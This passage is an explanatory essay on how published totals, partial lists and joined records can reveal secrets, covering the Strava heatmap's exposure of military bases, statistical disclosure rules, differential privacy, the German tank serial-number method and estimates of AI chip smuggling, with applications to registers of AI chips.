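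Strava's users record their runs, rides and swims by GPS and share them with each other. On November 1, 2017, the company released a new version of its Global Heatmap, on which a route glows more brightly the more people have used it. *Blind maps and blue dots* (Grootens, 2020) reconstructs how Strava made the map.

Strava started with two years of activities that users had shared publicly. Sharing was the default, and Grootens says most people never changed the setting. The company dropped recordings that were too fast to be exercise, such as those left running in a car, and recordings that stayed in one place, such as gym sessions. It then added up the rest without names. A line on the map showed how much activity had been recorded along a route in those two years, but not who had been there or when.

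Strava also shifted every point randomly by up to about two metres. This made busy paths look wider and corrected for phones that move a runner's recorded position onto the nearest road. A two-metre shift is too small to hide a running track or an airfield.

How Strava set the brightness mattered more. On a plain scale, only the most popular places in the world would have been visible. Strava drew the map in square tiles and evened out the contrast, so that quiet areas also showed a range from dark to light. Grootens notes that this made the brightness accurate within a tile but not across the whole map. A well-used track in an empty desert could stand out about as clearly as a path in a city park, although far fewer people ran on the track.

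Reports disagree about how much data went into the map. The cycling site road.cc listed Strava's launch figures as over 1 billion activities from over 10 million users, 3 trillion coordinate pairs and 12 trillion pixels. Many articles repeat a tweet that gave 13 trillion GPS points. The tweet probably confused points with pixels, since Trend Micro's *Strava Publishes Heatmap, Inadvertently Exposes Military Sites* gives 3 trillion points and 13 trillion pixels.

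Strava's other figures support the lower count of 3 trillion points. The activities lasted 200,000 years in total, or about 6.3 trillion seconds, so 3 trillion points is about one every two seconds. Thirteen trillion would be about two every second, but sports watches normally record at most one.

### What Nathan Ruser noticed

Nathan Ruser, an Australian student of international security, posted that tweet on January 27, 2018, when the map had been online for almost three months. He wrote that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable" on it. According to Trend Micro, he also identified a Russian operating area at Khmeimim in Syria and a Turkish patrol. Journalists then searched the map and found more.

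Bases in Europe and North America were on the map too, but they were hard to pick out among everyone else's exercise. In a war zone, few people other than soldiers and aid workers were likely to wear an expensive fitness tracker (Fortune, 2018).

Suppose 200 soldiers use Strava to record their jogs around a base. In a city with 100,000 other Strava users, they make up 0.2 percent of the total, and their loop is one of thousands. In a desert province where the only other users are ten aid workers, the soldiers make up 95 percent, and a map of everyone's exercise is in effect a map of the soldiers. Deleting any one soldier's data barely changes the map, since the other 199 run the same loop.

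The map could still mislead. *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), by Bellingcat, a group that specialises in investigations from public sources, warned that Americans were far more likely to appear on the map than Russians, so a dark area might still contain a Russian base. Some bright sites in the Middle East were not Western, such as one in Aden, Yemen, where the United Arab Emirates had deployed Patriot missiles. Bellingcat advised checking any find against older satellite images.

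### What the map added to satellite images

Those satellite images already showed where most of the bases were, along with their buildings and fences. The heatmap also showed that people were living there, which paths they used inside the fence and which roads they took outside it.

Some locations did come as a surprise. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, says the 2018 discoveries included a previously unknown American base in Niger. The Guardian, quoted in FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map*, described a large base that was invisible on the satellite views of Google Maps and Apple Maps but whose internal layout was clear on Strava. This doesn't contradict Bellingcat, because free consumer maps can be years out of date or omit sensitive sites, and a government can buy or take better pictures. The Strava map therefore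 gave a militia with a laptop much more new information than it gave Russia or China.

Strava's heatmap merged two years of activity, so it showed where people regularly went but not when. A road that patrols used often could appear as a bright line, but an attacker couldn't tell from it when the next patrol would pass. A base that had closed a year earlier would still appear on the map.

Strava's website filled some of these gaps with public profiles, where users posted individual activities that could link a base to a person. Wired reported that the researcher Paul Dietrich claimed to have used data from the site to track a French soldier from an overseas deployment back home. The heatmap contained no names, but people could use it to decide which profiles to look for.

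### What Strava and the Pentagon changed

Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, first promised to work with the military and governments on sensitive data, according to Business Insider's *Strava CEO responds after the company's heat map may have compromised secret*. In March 2018, under pressure from US lawmakers, the company changed the map. Road.cc reported that only registered users could see street-level detail, and that places with little activity stayed dark until several users had posted from them. Strava would also refresh the map every month to remove data that users had since made private.

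According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Quarles maintained that users had shared their data voluntarily and specifically to make it public. This was true of each user, but a soldier who agreed to publish a run couldn't agree for the other 199, and the outline of the base came from all their runs together.

The March changes had the same weakness. Requiring several users protects a lone runner on a remote road, but a base with 200 joggers easily meets that requirement. Registration keeps out casual visitors, but a foreign intelligence service can open an account.

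The Pentagon was better placed to protect the group because it could give orders to everyone in it. Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review (University of Hawaii–West Oahu, *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations*, 2018). On August 3, 2018, his deputy, Patrick Shanahan, issued a memo banning staff from using geolocation features on personal and government devices in operational areas. Outside those areas, the memo only advised leaders to "consider the inherent risks" (Bertuca, *DOD bans geolocation apps in operational areas*, 2018). The Army itself had given some soldiers fitness trackers in 2013 to improve their health.

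### Exposures up to 2026

The ban didn't end the problem, but most of the later cases came from activities that individuals had posted, so they involved linking more than summing. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists a 2020 case in which 14 members of the SAS, a British special forces unit, were identified at their Hereford base. Two years later, an Israeli organisation found a security flaw in Strava that exposed 100 people at six secret bases.

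In March 2026, Le Monde used a sailor's exercise data to locate the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in the eastern Mediterranean. President Macron had already announced that the carrier group was moving there (The Maritime Executive, 2026), so the newspaper added the ship's exact position. That was most of what there was to keep secret, because the ship could be a hundred kilometres away by the next morning.

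In April, McDonald (2026) reported in *‘Beggars belief!’ Over 500 British troops expose their locations in sensitive military* that more than 500 British personnel had exposed their locations at sensitive sites. The Ministry of Defence told the broadcaster LBC that it didn't consider fitness apps an operational threat and that the locations of bases were already public. That is a fair answer about a submarine base that appears on maps, but it doesn't cover the names of the people who work there, which LBC said the data would reveal.

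The largest case came in August, during the war between the United States and Iran. Sky News found over 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites across the US Central Command region, many of which Iran later attacked. Slayton describes how troops at Muwaffaq Al Salti Air Base in Jordan regularly posted runs, paused in March and resumed in April, this time mostly around the barracks. In July, an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. Slayton gives no evidence that these runs led Iran to the target, and Iran may well have had other sources.

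With the runs, as with the heatmap, nobody needed to know who the runners were. Forty anonymous runs around one block of buildings would have revealed the barracks just as well as forty named ones.

### Dominance in official statistics

Statistical agencies dealt with this problem long before fitness apps. They collect figures from individual companies under a promise of confidentiality and publish totals by industry and region. If a region has one huge steelworks and three small workshops, its total steel output is roughly the output of the steelworks, a problem statisticians call dominance. A rule requiring at least three contributors to each total wouldn't protect the steelworks, because the region has four.

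One of the standard tests for it is the p-percent rule. Let *T* be the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe to publish if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁.

The left-hand side is the total minus the two largest contributions. The rule covers the case where the second-largest contributor wants to know the largest one's figure, *x*₁. That contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to get *x*₁ plus the remainder, so the remainder is the error in its estimate. If this error is less than *p* percent of *x*₁, the estimate is too accurate.

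Checking this one pair is enough. The second-largest contributor can subtract more from the total than any other competitor of the largest, so its estimate has the smallest error. That error is also smallest as a percentage when the target is the largest company. If this pair passes the check, every other pair will pass it for the same subtraction.

#### Three operators

Suppose a country has three operators of AI chips, with 500,000, 300,000 and 40,000 chips, and its government publishes only the total of 840,000. An outsider who knows nothing else learns little about any one operator. But the second-largest operator can subtract its own 300,000 and learn that the largest has at most 540,000 chips, which is only 8 percent above the true number. Subtracting the two largest operators from the total leaves 40,000 chips. The total fails the rule at *p* = 10, which requires at least 50,000 (10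 percent of the largest operator's 500,000), but passes at *p* = 5, which requires only 25,000.

The 540,000 is only an upper limit on the largest operator's chips, because the second operator can't tell from the total alone how many belong to each of its two rivals. But it probably knows from customers and the trade press that the third operator is small. If it can estimate the third operator's chips to within 30 percent, it knows that company has at least 28,000, which lowers the limit for the largest to 512,000. The error is now 2.4 percent. Agencies have a stricter version of the rule, the pq rule, which allows for such outside knowledge. If everyone can already estimate each contribution to within *q* percent, only *q* percent of the remainder still protects the largest company.

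Operators can also pool what they know. If the second and third add their counts together and subtract 340,000, they get exactly 500,000.

A chip vendor is in an even better position than a contributor to infer others' figures from a total. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold, so if a government published a total for all makes of AI chip, Nvidia could subtract its own sales and estimate how many its competitors had supplied. The p-percent rule checks only what one contributor can learn about another, so a regulator that applied it mechanically would miss what a vendor could learn.

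#### Who counts as a contributor

The result of the test depends on what the agency counts as one contributor. Suppose the 200 soldiers and ten aid workers in the desert province all run equally often. If the agency counts each person separately, the province passes easily, because removing any two people leaves 208. If it counts the army as one contributor, the two largest contributors are the army, with 200, and one aid worker, with 1. Removing them leaves 9, which is less than 10 percent of 200, so the province fails.

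Strava's data protection treated each user as one contributor, which suited users who worried about stalkers. The Pentagon needed a test that treated its whole force as a single contributor. A regulator for AI chips also has to choose whether to treat each chip, site, company or country as one contributor, and a total that is safe for one of these can expose another.

### Subtracting one total from another

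A total that passes the test can still become unsafe when someone compares it with another. Suppose a region has twelve data centres with a total of 410,000 AI chips, spread fairly evenly among the operators. The regulator publishes this total and, in a separate table, reports that the commercial data centres have 385,000 chips. Both totals include many operators and pass the p-percent rule. But the only non-commercial site is a government laboratory, so anyone who subtracts the second total from the first learns that the laboratory has 25,000 chips.

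Neither table lists the laboratory's count. The reader also needs to know that there is exactly one non-commercial site, which a planning notice or a press release about its opening might reveal.

Leaving out an unsafe number doesn't solve the problem by itself. Say the regulator withholds the count for a northern region because one company dominates it, but publishes 610,000 for the south, 450,000 for the east and 1,900,000 for the whole country. A reader can subtract the two regions from the national total and recover the missing 840,000. The regulator would have to withhold a second region's count, say the east's, so that readers learn only that the north and east have 1,290,000 between them.

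Statisticians call this complementary suppression. It is laborious for large tables, because the agency has to check every number that readers could derive by adding and subtracting the published ones. It also removes useful information, because the agency withholds the harmless eastern figure only to protect the northern one.

Exposure through subtraction is even harder to prevent when separate agencies publish the totals. An energy ministry, a customs agency and an export-control office could each publish a total that is safe alone, without anyone checking what the differences between them reveal. Their definitions would rarely match exactly, which adds some accidental protection. If one agency counts chips delivered and another counts chips installed, the difference between their totals includes chips still in warehouses.

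### What noise can hide

Agencies can also add random noise to what they publish. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, gives an exact measure of how much protection the noise provides. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contributor's data is missing from *D*′. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

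Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 11 percent likelier with a given person in the data than without them. Someone who reads the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person took part. Unlike the p-percent rule, this holds whatever else the reader knows, and the guarantee weakens in a predictable way as an agency publishes more results.

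For a simple total, a common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a sharp peak. The typical size of the noise is the most that one contributor can change the total, divided by ε.

In the three-operator country, the result again depends on whether a contributor is a chip or an operator. If the government wants to hide a single chip, one contributor changes the total by 1, and the typical noise at ε = 0.1 is 10 chips. The published total might then be 840,012 or 839,991, which is close enough to the true figure that both the total and the second operator's subtraction remain as useful as before. If the government wants to hide a whole operator that might have up to 500,000 chips, the typical noise at ε = 0.1 is 5 million, about six times the true total. Even at ε = 1, a much weaker guarantee, it is 500,000. The dominant operator accounts for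 most of the total, so noise large enough to hide that operator also makes the total useless.

Differential privacy protects groups less than individuals. If it protects one person at ε, it protects a group of *k* people only at *k* × ε. For 100 soldiers and ε = 0.1, that gives 10, so a result could be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier with the soldiers in the data than without them. Differential privacy could have hidden whether a particular soldier's runs were in Strava's heatmap, but with that setting it couldn't have promised to hide the base.

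Differential privacy is designed to let researchers learn facts about a population without learning about its members. The existence of a busy base is such a fact, and so is a country's total number of AI chips. If that total is the secret, a method that keeps it accurate does not protect it, however well it hides each chip.

### Totals of AI chips

A few companies own most AI chips, which makes the chips more like steelworks than joggers. The market research firm Omdia estimated that the largest buyers of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024 included Microsoft with about 485,000, Meta with 224,000, Amazon with 196,000 and Google with 169,000. These estimates show how concentrated the buying was, but they are two years old and leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, so they are a poor guide to who owns the most computing capacity now.

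A total this concentrated can still pass the p-percent rule. If a regulator published only the four companies' total of 1,074,000, Meta could subtract its own chips and get 850,000, which is 75 percent more than Microsoft actually bought. The estimate is too high because it includes the 365,000 chips that Amazon and Google bought. A total fails the rule only when the largest company's figure is much bigger than the combined figures of all the companies below the second largest.

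Outside estimates remove much of that protection. If Meta could estimate Amazon's and Google's purchases to within 10 percent, its estimate of their combined purchases would be off by at most about 36,500 chips. Meta could then put an upper limit of about 521,500 on Microsoft's purchases, which is less than 8 percent too high, so the total fails the pq rule at *q* = 10 even though it passes the ordinary rule at *p* = 10. Firms like Omdia sell such estimates, although nobody outside the companies can be sure that they are accurate to within 10 percent.

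Totals for smaller areas are less safe to publish. A total for the whole United States combines many operators, but a county may have only one large AI data centre, and then the county's total would be almost the same as that site's. The same is true of many countries. If the Commerce Department compiled a register of American chips abroad and published totals by country, it would reveal roughly how many chips the main operator holds wherever one company or state-backed project dominates.

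Publishing a heatmap of chips would repeat Strava's mistake almost exactly. One more cluster would barely change the colour of northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, but the same cluster would be the only bright spot in a rural district with no other computing. Evening out the contrast so that districts with little computing show up would make that cluster even easier to spot.

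For a government's own strategic secrets, even the safest total is often no safer to publish than the full list. A rival planning export controls or judging who is ahead in AI wants to know a country's overall capacity, and a total provides that in one number. Summing does remove the detail an attacker or saboteur would need, such as which building to target. Whether a chip total is safe to publish therefore depends on which of the five questions the government wants to leave unanswered. A national total reveals how much capacity a country has but mostly hides where the chips are and, unless there is only one plausible owner, whose they are.

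### The EU's data centre scheme

The European Union already collects data on individual data centres and publishes totals. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, and a March 2024 regulation set out the details. The first reports were due by September 15, 2024, and later ones are due by May 15 each year. Each report gives the site's owner, operator, location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. Data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt.

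The reports go into a European database. The regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, and the public sees only aggregated results, such as those for a whole member state.

The scheme doesn't count AI chips, but power is a fair substitute for a chip count at a site that contains little else. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and its share of the cooling, the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold corresponds to roughly 330 chips, so even quite small AI clusters reach it. But most European data centres run ordinary servers, so converting a national power total into AI chips would usually give far too high a number.

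It would work much better in a small country with one large AI site. Suppose such a country reports 100 megawatts of installed power, of which an AI campus has 80, an ordinary cloud operator 15 and several small companies 5. The small companies' 5 megawatts are less than 10 percent of the campus's 80, so the total fails the p-percent rule at *p* = 10. The cloud operator can subtract its own 15 megawatts and learn that the campus has at most 85, enough for about 57,000 chips, when the true figure is about 53,000. The confidentiality clause protects the campus's own report, but the published total reveals almost the same information.

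Requiring a minimum number of data centres per country wouldn't prevent this, for the same reason that Strava's minimum number of users didn't hide bases. The Commission could merge small countries into one group, publish ranges such as "50 to 150 megawatts", or test each total for dominance and withhold those that fail. If it withheld one country's total, it would also have to ensure that nobody could calculate it by subtracting the other countries' totals from the EU total.

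Confidentiality has a drawback here that it doesn't have for a military base. People who live near a data centre want to know how much water and electricity that site uses, and they can't learn this from a national total. The directive requires member states to make operators publish a list of facts about their data centres, except for information that the law protects as a business secret. The later regulation goes further than that exception by treating all the individual figures in the database as confidential. Operators can therefore cite the regulation to withhold figures that neighbours can cite the directive to request.

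The two sides don't have to treat every field alike. A site's annual water use matters a great deal to its neighbours but gives a rival only a rough idea of its computing capacity, because cooling systems differ widely. Installed power is more revealing, though the grid connection may already be in a public planning file. The regulation protects both fields equally.

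## Counting: how a partial list reveals a total

In 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission warned its classifiers that production and shipping records could together reveal totals that should be secret, even when each record covered too little material or too short a time to need classification. The Commission's remedy, quoted in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the totals from the rest.

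This remedy works only if officials know how many records are enough to reveal the total. A rival who only wants an estimate needs far fewer than the full list. If the records carry serial numbers, 20 out of a million can be enough. A rival who adds up the records to get the total needs nearly all of them, because a sum with half its terms missing is badly wrong. The puzzle of how many missile silos a list can include before it becomes secret rests on a similar idea.

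### Serial numbers on German tanks

Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how analysts at the American Embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. German factories numbered their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. The analysts started with tyres, then collected about 1,200 chassis numbers from tanks. Most of these came from captured papers such as log books and repair records, and only a few from the tanks themselves.

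The chassis numbers had gaps because factories started each new model at a round hundred, often without using up the previous hundred. The analysts measured the gaps from the last two digits, which would have been spread evenly if the factories had filled every block of 100. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent of the numbers ended in 00 to 25 and only 10 percent in 76 to 100. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) describes the task as estimating the number of tanks in each block separately.

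After the war, Ruggles and Brodie could check the results against German records. The table compares Allied intelligence estimates of monthly tank production, estimates based on serial numbers, and the German armaments ministry's figures.

| Month | Intelligence estimate | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
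| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The intelligence estimates were 4.5 to 8 times too high. Agents and prisoners gave so many contradictory reports that analysts chose numbers that seemed reasonable, and Germany's early victories made large numbers seem reasonable. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 percent too high, but the other two were within 10 percent of the actual number.

### The formula

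In the simplest case, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps. If the enemy captures *k* of them at random and the highest number among them is *m*, then

estimated total = *m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1.

The statistician Leo Goodman published this formula in 1952. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains it in terms of gaps. Each of the *k* captured numbers has a gap below it, and these gaps contain the *m* − *k* unseen numbers below *m*, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*. The gap above *m* is probably about the same size, and adding it to *m* gives the formula.

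Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive it from probabilities instead. Let *N* be the true total. For the highest captured number to be exactly *m*, the other *k* − 1 tanks must come from the *m* − 1 lower numbers, so

Pr(highest = *m*) = C(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) ÷ C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging *m* over these probabilities gives *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). With one captured tank, this is the middle of the range, and with more tanks it moves towards *N*. Solving for *N* and using the observed *m* in place of the average gives the same formula.

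Doubling the average serial number is a more obvious method, but it can produce an impossible answer. In an example from Scientific American, the serial numbers of 15 captured tanks average about 119, which suggests a total of 237, but one of the tanks is number 242. The formula gives 257.

Suppose a chip vendor numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and a thief obtains 20 serial numbers at random, the highest of which is 950,000. The estimated total is 950,000 × 1.05 − 1, or about 997,500 chips. The method's typical error is roughly the total divided by *k*, or 5 percent of the total here, and the thief can be 95 percent confident that the total is below about 1.1 million. The 20 chips are only 0.002 percent of the estimated total, so to apply the Commission's remedy to such records, officials would have to classify all but a handful of them.

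The wartime analysts made one estimate from even less evidence, the wheels of two Panther tanks. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. Among about 20 tyres from one maker, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts concluded that the maker had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. After allowing for spare wheels, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

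### When serial numbers mislead

The formula assumes consecutive numbers that start at 1. A vendor might instead start a new chip model wherever the previous one ended. Clark and colleagues solve this by using the spread *s* between the lowest and highest numbers seen:

estimated total = *s* × (1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1.

If the lowest of the thief's 20 numbers is 41,000, the spread is 909,000 and the estimate is about 1,005,000, so not knowing the starting point reduces accuracy only slightly. A separate series that nobody has sampled causes a bigger error. Allied analysts estimated that Germany had built at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, but the actual number was 1,900. Many of the rockets they missed were test models, which had their own serial numbers and which Germany never fired at England or Belgium. The analysts' estimates for later periods, based on at most 25 rockets, were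 within 17 percent of the actual numbers.

The formula also assumes a random sample. Twenty chips from three servers that left the factory together probably have serial numbers in three tight groups, so the thief has closer to three independent observations than 20. The sample can also leave out whole types of item. The analysts underestimated German assault guns by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943, largely because the teams who recorded markings neglected those guns.

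An accurate count of components can overstate the number of finished weapons. The analysts used serial numbers on components to estimate that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal had delayed assembly, and Germany had probably finished no more than 6,000 bombs. An estimate based on AI chip serial numbers would similarly cover all the chips a vendor has made, including any still waiting for a building or a power connection.

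A vendor can defeat the formula by giving chips random identifiers. With 12-digit numbers drawn at random, the highest of 20 will probably be near 950 billion whether the vendor has made ten thousand chips or ten million. However, the vendor then needs a table to find out when it made a given chip, and can't recall a faulty batch by announcing a range of numbers. Encrypting a sequential number with a secret key avoids the table, since anyone with the key can recover the original order.

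### When a few sites hold most of the chips

Many records don't have useful serial numbers, so a spy who steals them has to estimate the total from the sizes of the entries. For example, a country might have 1,000,000 chips at 100 AI sites. Ten large sites have 80,000 chips each, which is 80 percent of the total, and the other 90 have about 2,200 each. A spy who steals ten records at random, and knows that there are 100 sites, can add up the chips in those records and multiply by ten. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many large sites are in the sample.

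| Large sites in the stolen ten | Chance | Spy's estimate of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 220,000 |
| One | 41% | 1,000,000 |
| Two | 20% | 1,780,000 |
| Three or more | 6% | 2,560,000 or more |

This is sampling error, the error that comes from which records ended up in the sample. The spy's method is unbiased, so the average of many such thefts would be correct. But the spy has only one set of records and can't tell which row of the table applies. The typical error is about 70 percent, and stealing 30 records instead of ten would only halve it. If the sites instead had around 10,000 chips each, varying by about 20 percent, ten random records would give a typical error of about 6 percent.

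A leak of the ten largest records is much more damaging. The spy can count 800,000 chips without estimating anything, and knows which sites to watch. The other 90 sites could have almost 80,000 chips each. But if the spy can estimate from local planning files that each has between 1,000 and 4,000, the national total would be between 890,000 and 1,160,000. Records from a few randomly chosen small sites would narrow this range further. Official surveys of businesses often work in the same way, covering every large company and a sample of the small ones.

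The invented country is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The p-percent rule tests published totals for this kind of dominance. Large sites are also the easiest to find without stealing anything, for example in satellite images, so a foreign analyst may already have much of the top ten.

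The Commission's remedy works better here than for serial numbers. If officials classify only the ten largest records, the unclassified ones add up to 200,000 chips, a fifth of the true total. But officials would also have to hide which records they had withheld, because a reader who saw a list of 100 named sites with ten blank entries would know exactly which sites to investigate.

### Two partial lists

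Someone with two incomplete lists can estimate how many items are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of the next catch has marks. An entry that appears on both lists corresponds to a marked fish in the second catch.

Suppose a rival steals a customs agency's list of 60 AI clusters and an electricity regulator's list of 50, and finds 20 clusters on both. The customs list includes 20 of the regulator's 50 clusters, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all the clusters in the country, there are 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. In general,

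estimated total = (entries on first list × entries on second list) ÷ entries on both.

The rival has seen 90 different clusters and can infer that about 60 more exist. A thief therefore gains less from the completeness of an official register, because two incomplete lists from other sources can give a fair idea of how many clusters are missing, though not where they are.

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in the overlap. With 15 shared clusters instead of 20, it would be 200, and with 25 it would be 120. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a cluster more or less likely to be on the other. Large clusters are likely to be noticed by both customs officers and electricity regulators, so real lists would probably share more entries than expected by chance, and the estimate would be too low. Lists that cover different regions would share fewer, and the estimate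 would be too high.

Random identifiers don't prevent this kind of estimate, because it only requires both lists to use the same identifier for the same chip. The keeper of a register could instead give each recipient a different set of identifiers. If an export-control office and an energy ministry each received chip records this way, someone who stole both sets couldn't find the overlap by matching identifiers.

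### Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers estimating how many AI chips have been smuggled into China have to start from the cases that came to light. One cautious approach is to treat a partial count as a minimum. The Federal Reserve (2026) does this with a dataset of Chinese AI clusters that includes only verified systems. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its figures almost certainly understate the true number.

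Other researchers have tried to estimate what the fragments leave out. Grunewald and Fist (2025) did this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They drew on reporting from six news outlets, including a story about an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 advertisements for banned servers and 75 for individual banned chips.

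Some sellers stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling individual chips. If all 57 server advertisements and 75 chip advertisements represented that much stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips. Grunewald and Fist consider these data patchy and unreliable. Some advertisements were probably fake, and the largest deals probably never appeared online.

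Their main estimate comes from a model that splits smuggling into two routes, and each route into factors such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sells in a year. They gave each factor a range and combined the ranges to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later median.

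#### Two routes to the same number

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers both 2024 and 2025 and estimates the same quantity in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with the chips reported in indictments and the press as leaving the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may not have arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detectable so far. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

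For the resale estimate, Epoch AI starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies their number, which it puts at between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one sells. Its estimate for a typical seller ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median estimate is 700,000. Averaging the two estimates gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

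Two other public estimates are similar, but they only weakly confirm the CNAS estimate. The resale half of Epoch AI's model builds on the CNAS model, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000. A mistake in the CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it covers only one route, and trade records can disagree for innocent reasons.

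Nobody knows how much Epoch AI's two sets of cases overlap, so capture-recapture can't give a reliable total. The resale cases with known quantities come to about 53,000 H100-equivalents. Five of them, covering about 9,200, also appear among the diversion cases. The other 44,000 come from a *Financial Times* report on sales in mid-2025 and may include chips that prosecutors later accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting. The formula gives about 1.6 million (282,000 × 53,000 ÷ 9,200) if none of those 44,000 are also among the diversion cases, and 282,000 if all of them are. Both figures are only illustrative because the lists aren't independent, since the five shared cases come from reports that followed the same chips from one end of the chain to the other. Serial numbers from both sides would show how much the lists overlap.

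#### Why the range is so wide

The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The report's main text puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, while a note gives the upper end as 60 percent. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI chose its median partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. That is a sensible starting point, but chip smugglers may be much better or worse at avoiding detection than tax evaders.

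The known cases also vary widely in size. Two of them, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 89 percent of the diversion total. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000. One more undiscovered scheme of that size would add about 110,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the combined total of the five cases that appear on both of Epoch AI's lists.

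Epoch AI's diversion cases include about 157,000 chips, yet they give a far less precise estimate of the total than the 20 serial numbers in the invented example. Those 20 were a random sample from a consecutive series, so the thief knew how they related to the whole. Nobody knows how the known smuggling cases relate to all smuggling, and finding more of them in the same way wouldn't show how many remain hidden. A fragment of an official register is often easier to interpret. If a stolen page is headed "page 3 of 40", or its entries are numbered consecutively, the thief knows roughly what fraction of the register it represents.

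## Linking: how joined records reveal an owner or a purpose

A rival who has estimated how many AI clusters a country has still doesn't know who uses them or for what. Those facts are usually in other files, such as a lease register or a list of government contracts, and the rival has to connect them to the right clusters.

Programmers call this connection a join. It works on any two tables that share a field, which is a column such as an address, a date or a serial number. For each row in one table, the computer looks for a row in the other with the same value in that field and, if it finds one, puts the two side by side. If a delivery log contains "14 Quarry Road, 6,000 chips" and a lease register contains "14 Quarry Road, Brightmere", the joined row suggests that Brightmere, an invented health company, has 6,000 chips.

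### The inference problem

Researchers who designed databases for the US military studied the risks of joins in the 1980s and 1990s. Their "multilevel" databases kept secret and unclassified data in one system and showed users only what their clearance allowed. Users could still deduce secret data from permitted answers, which the researchers called the inference problem. Teresa Lunt of SRI International examined this problem in her 1989 paper *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*. Sushil Jajodia surveyed the proposed solutions in Burns's *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993), a collection of workshop papers.

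The standard example is an employer who lets anyone see the names of all employees and all the salaries, but keeps secret who earns what. The database designer puts names and salaries in separate tables with unrelated record numbers, and makes the table that matches the numbers secret. A user without clearance can then read both lists without learning anyone's salary.

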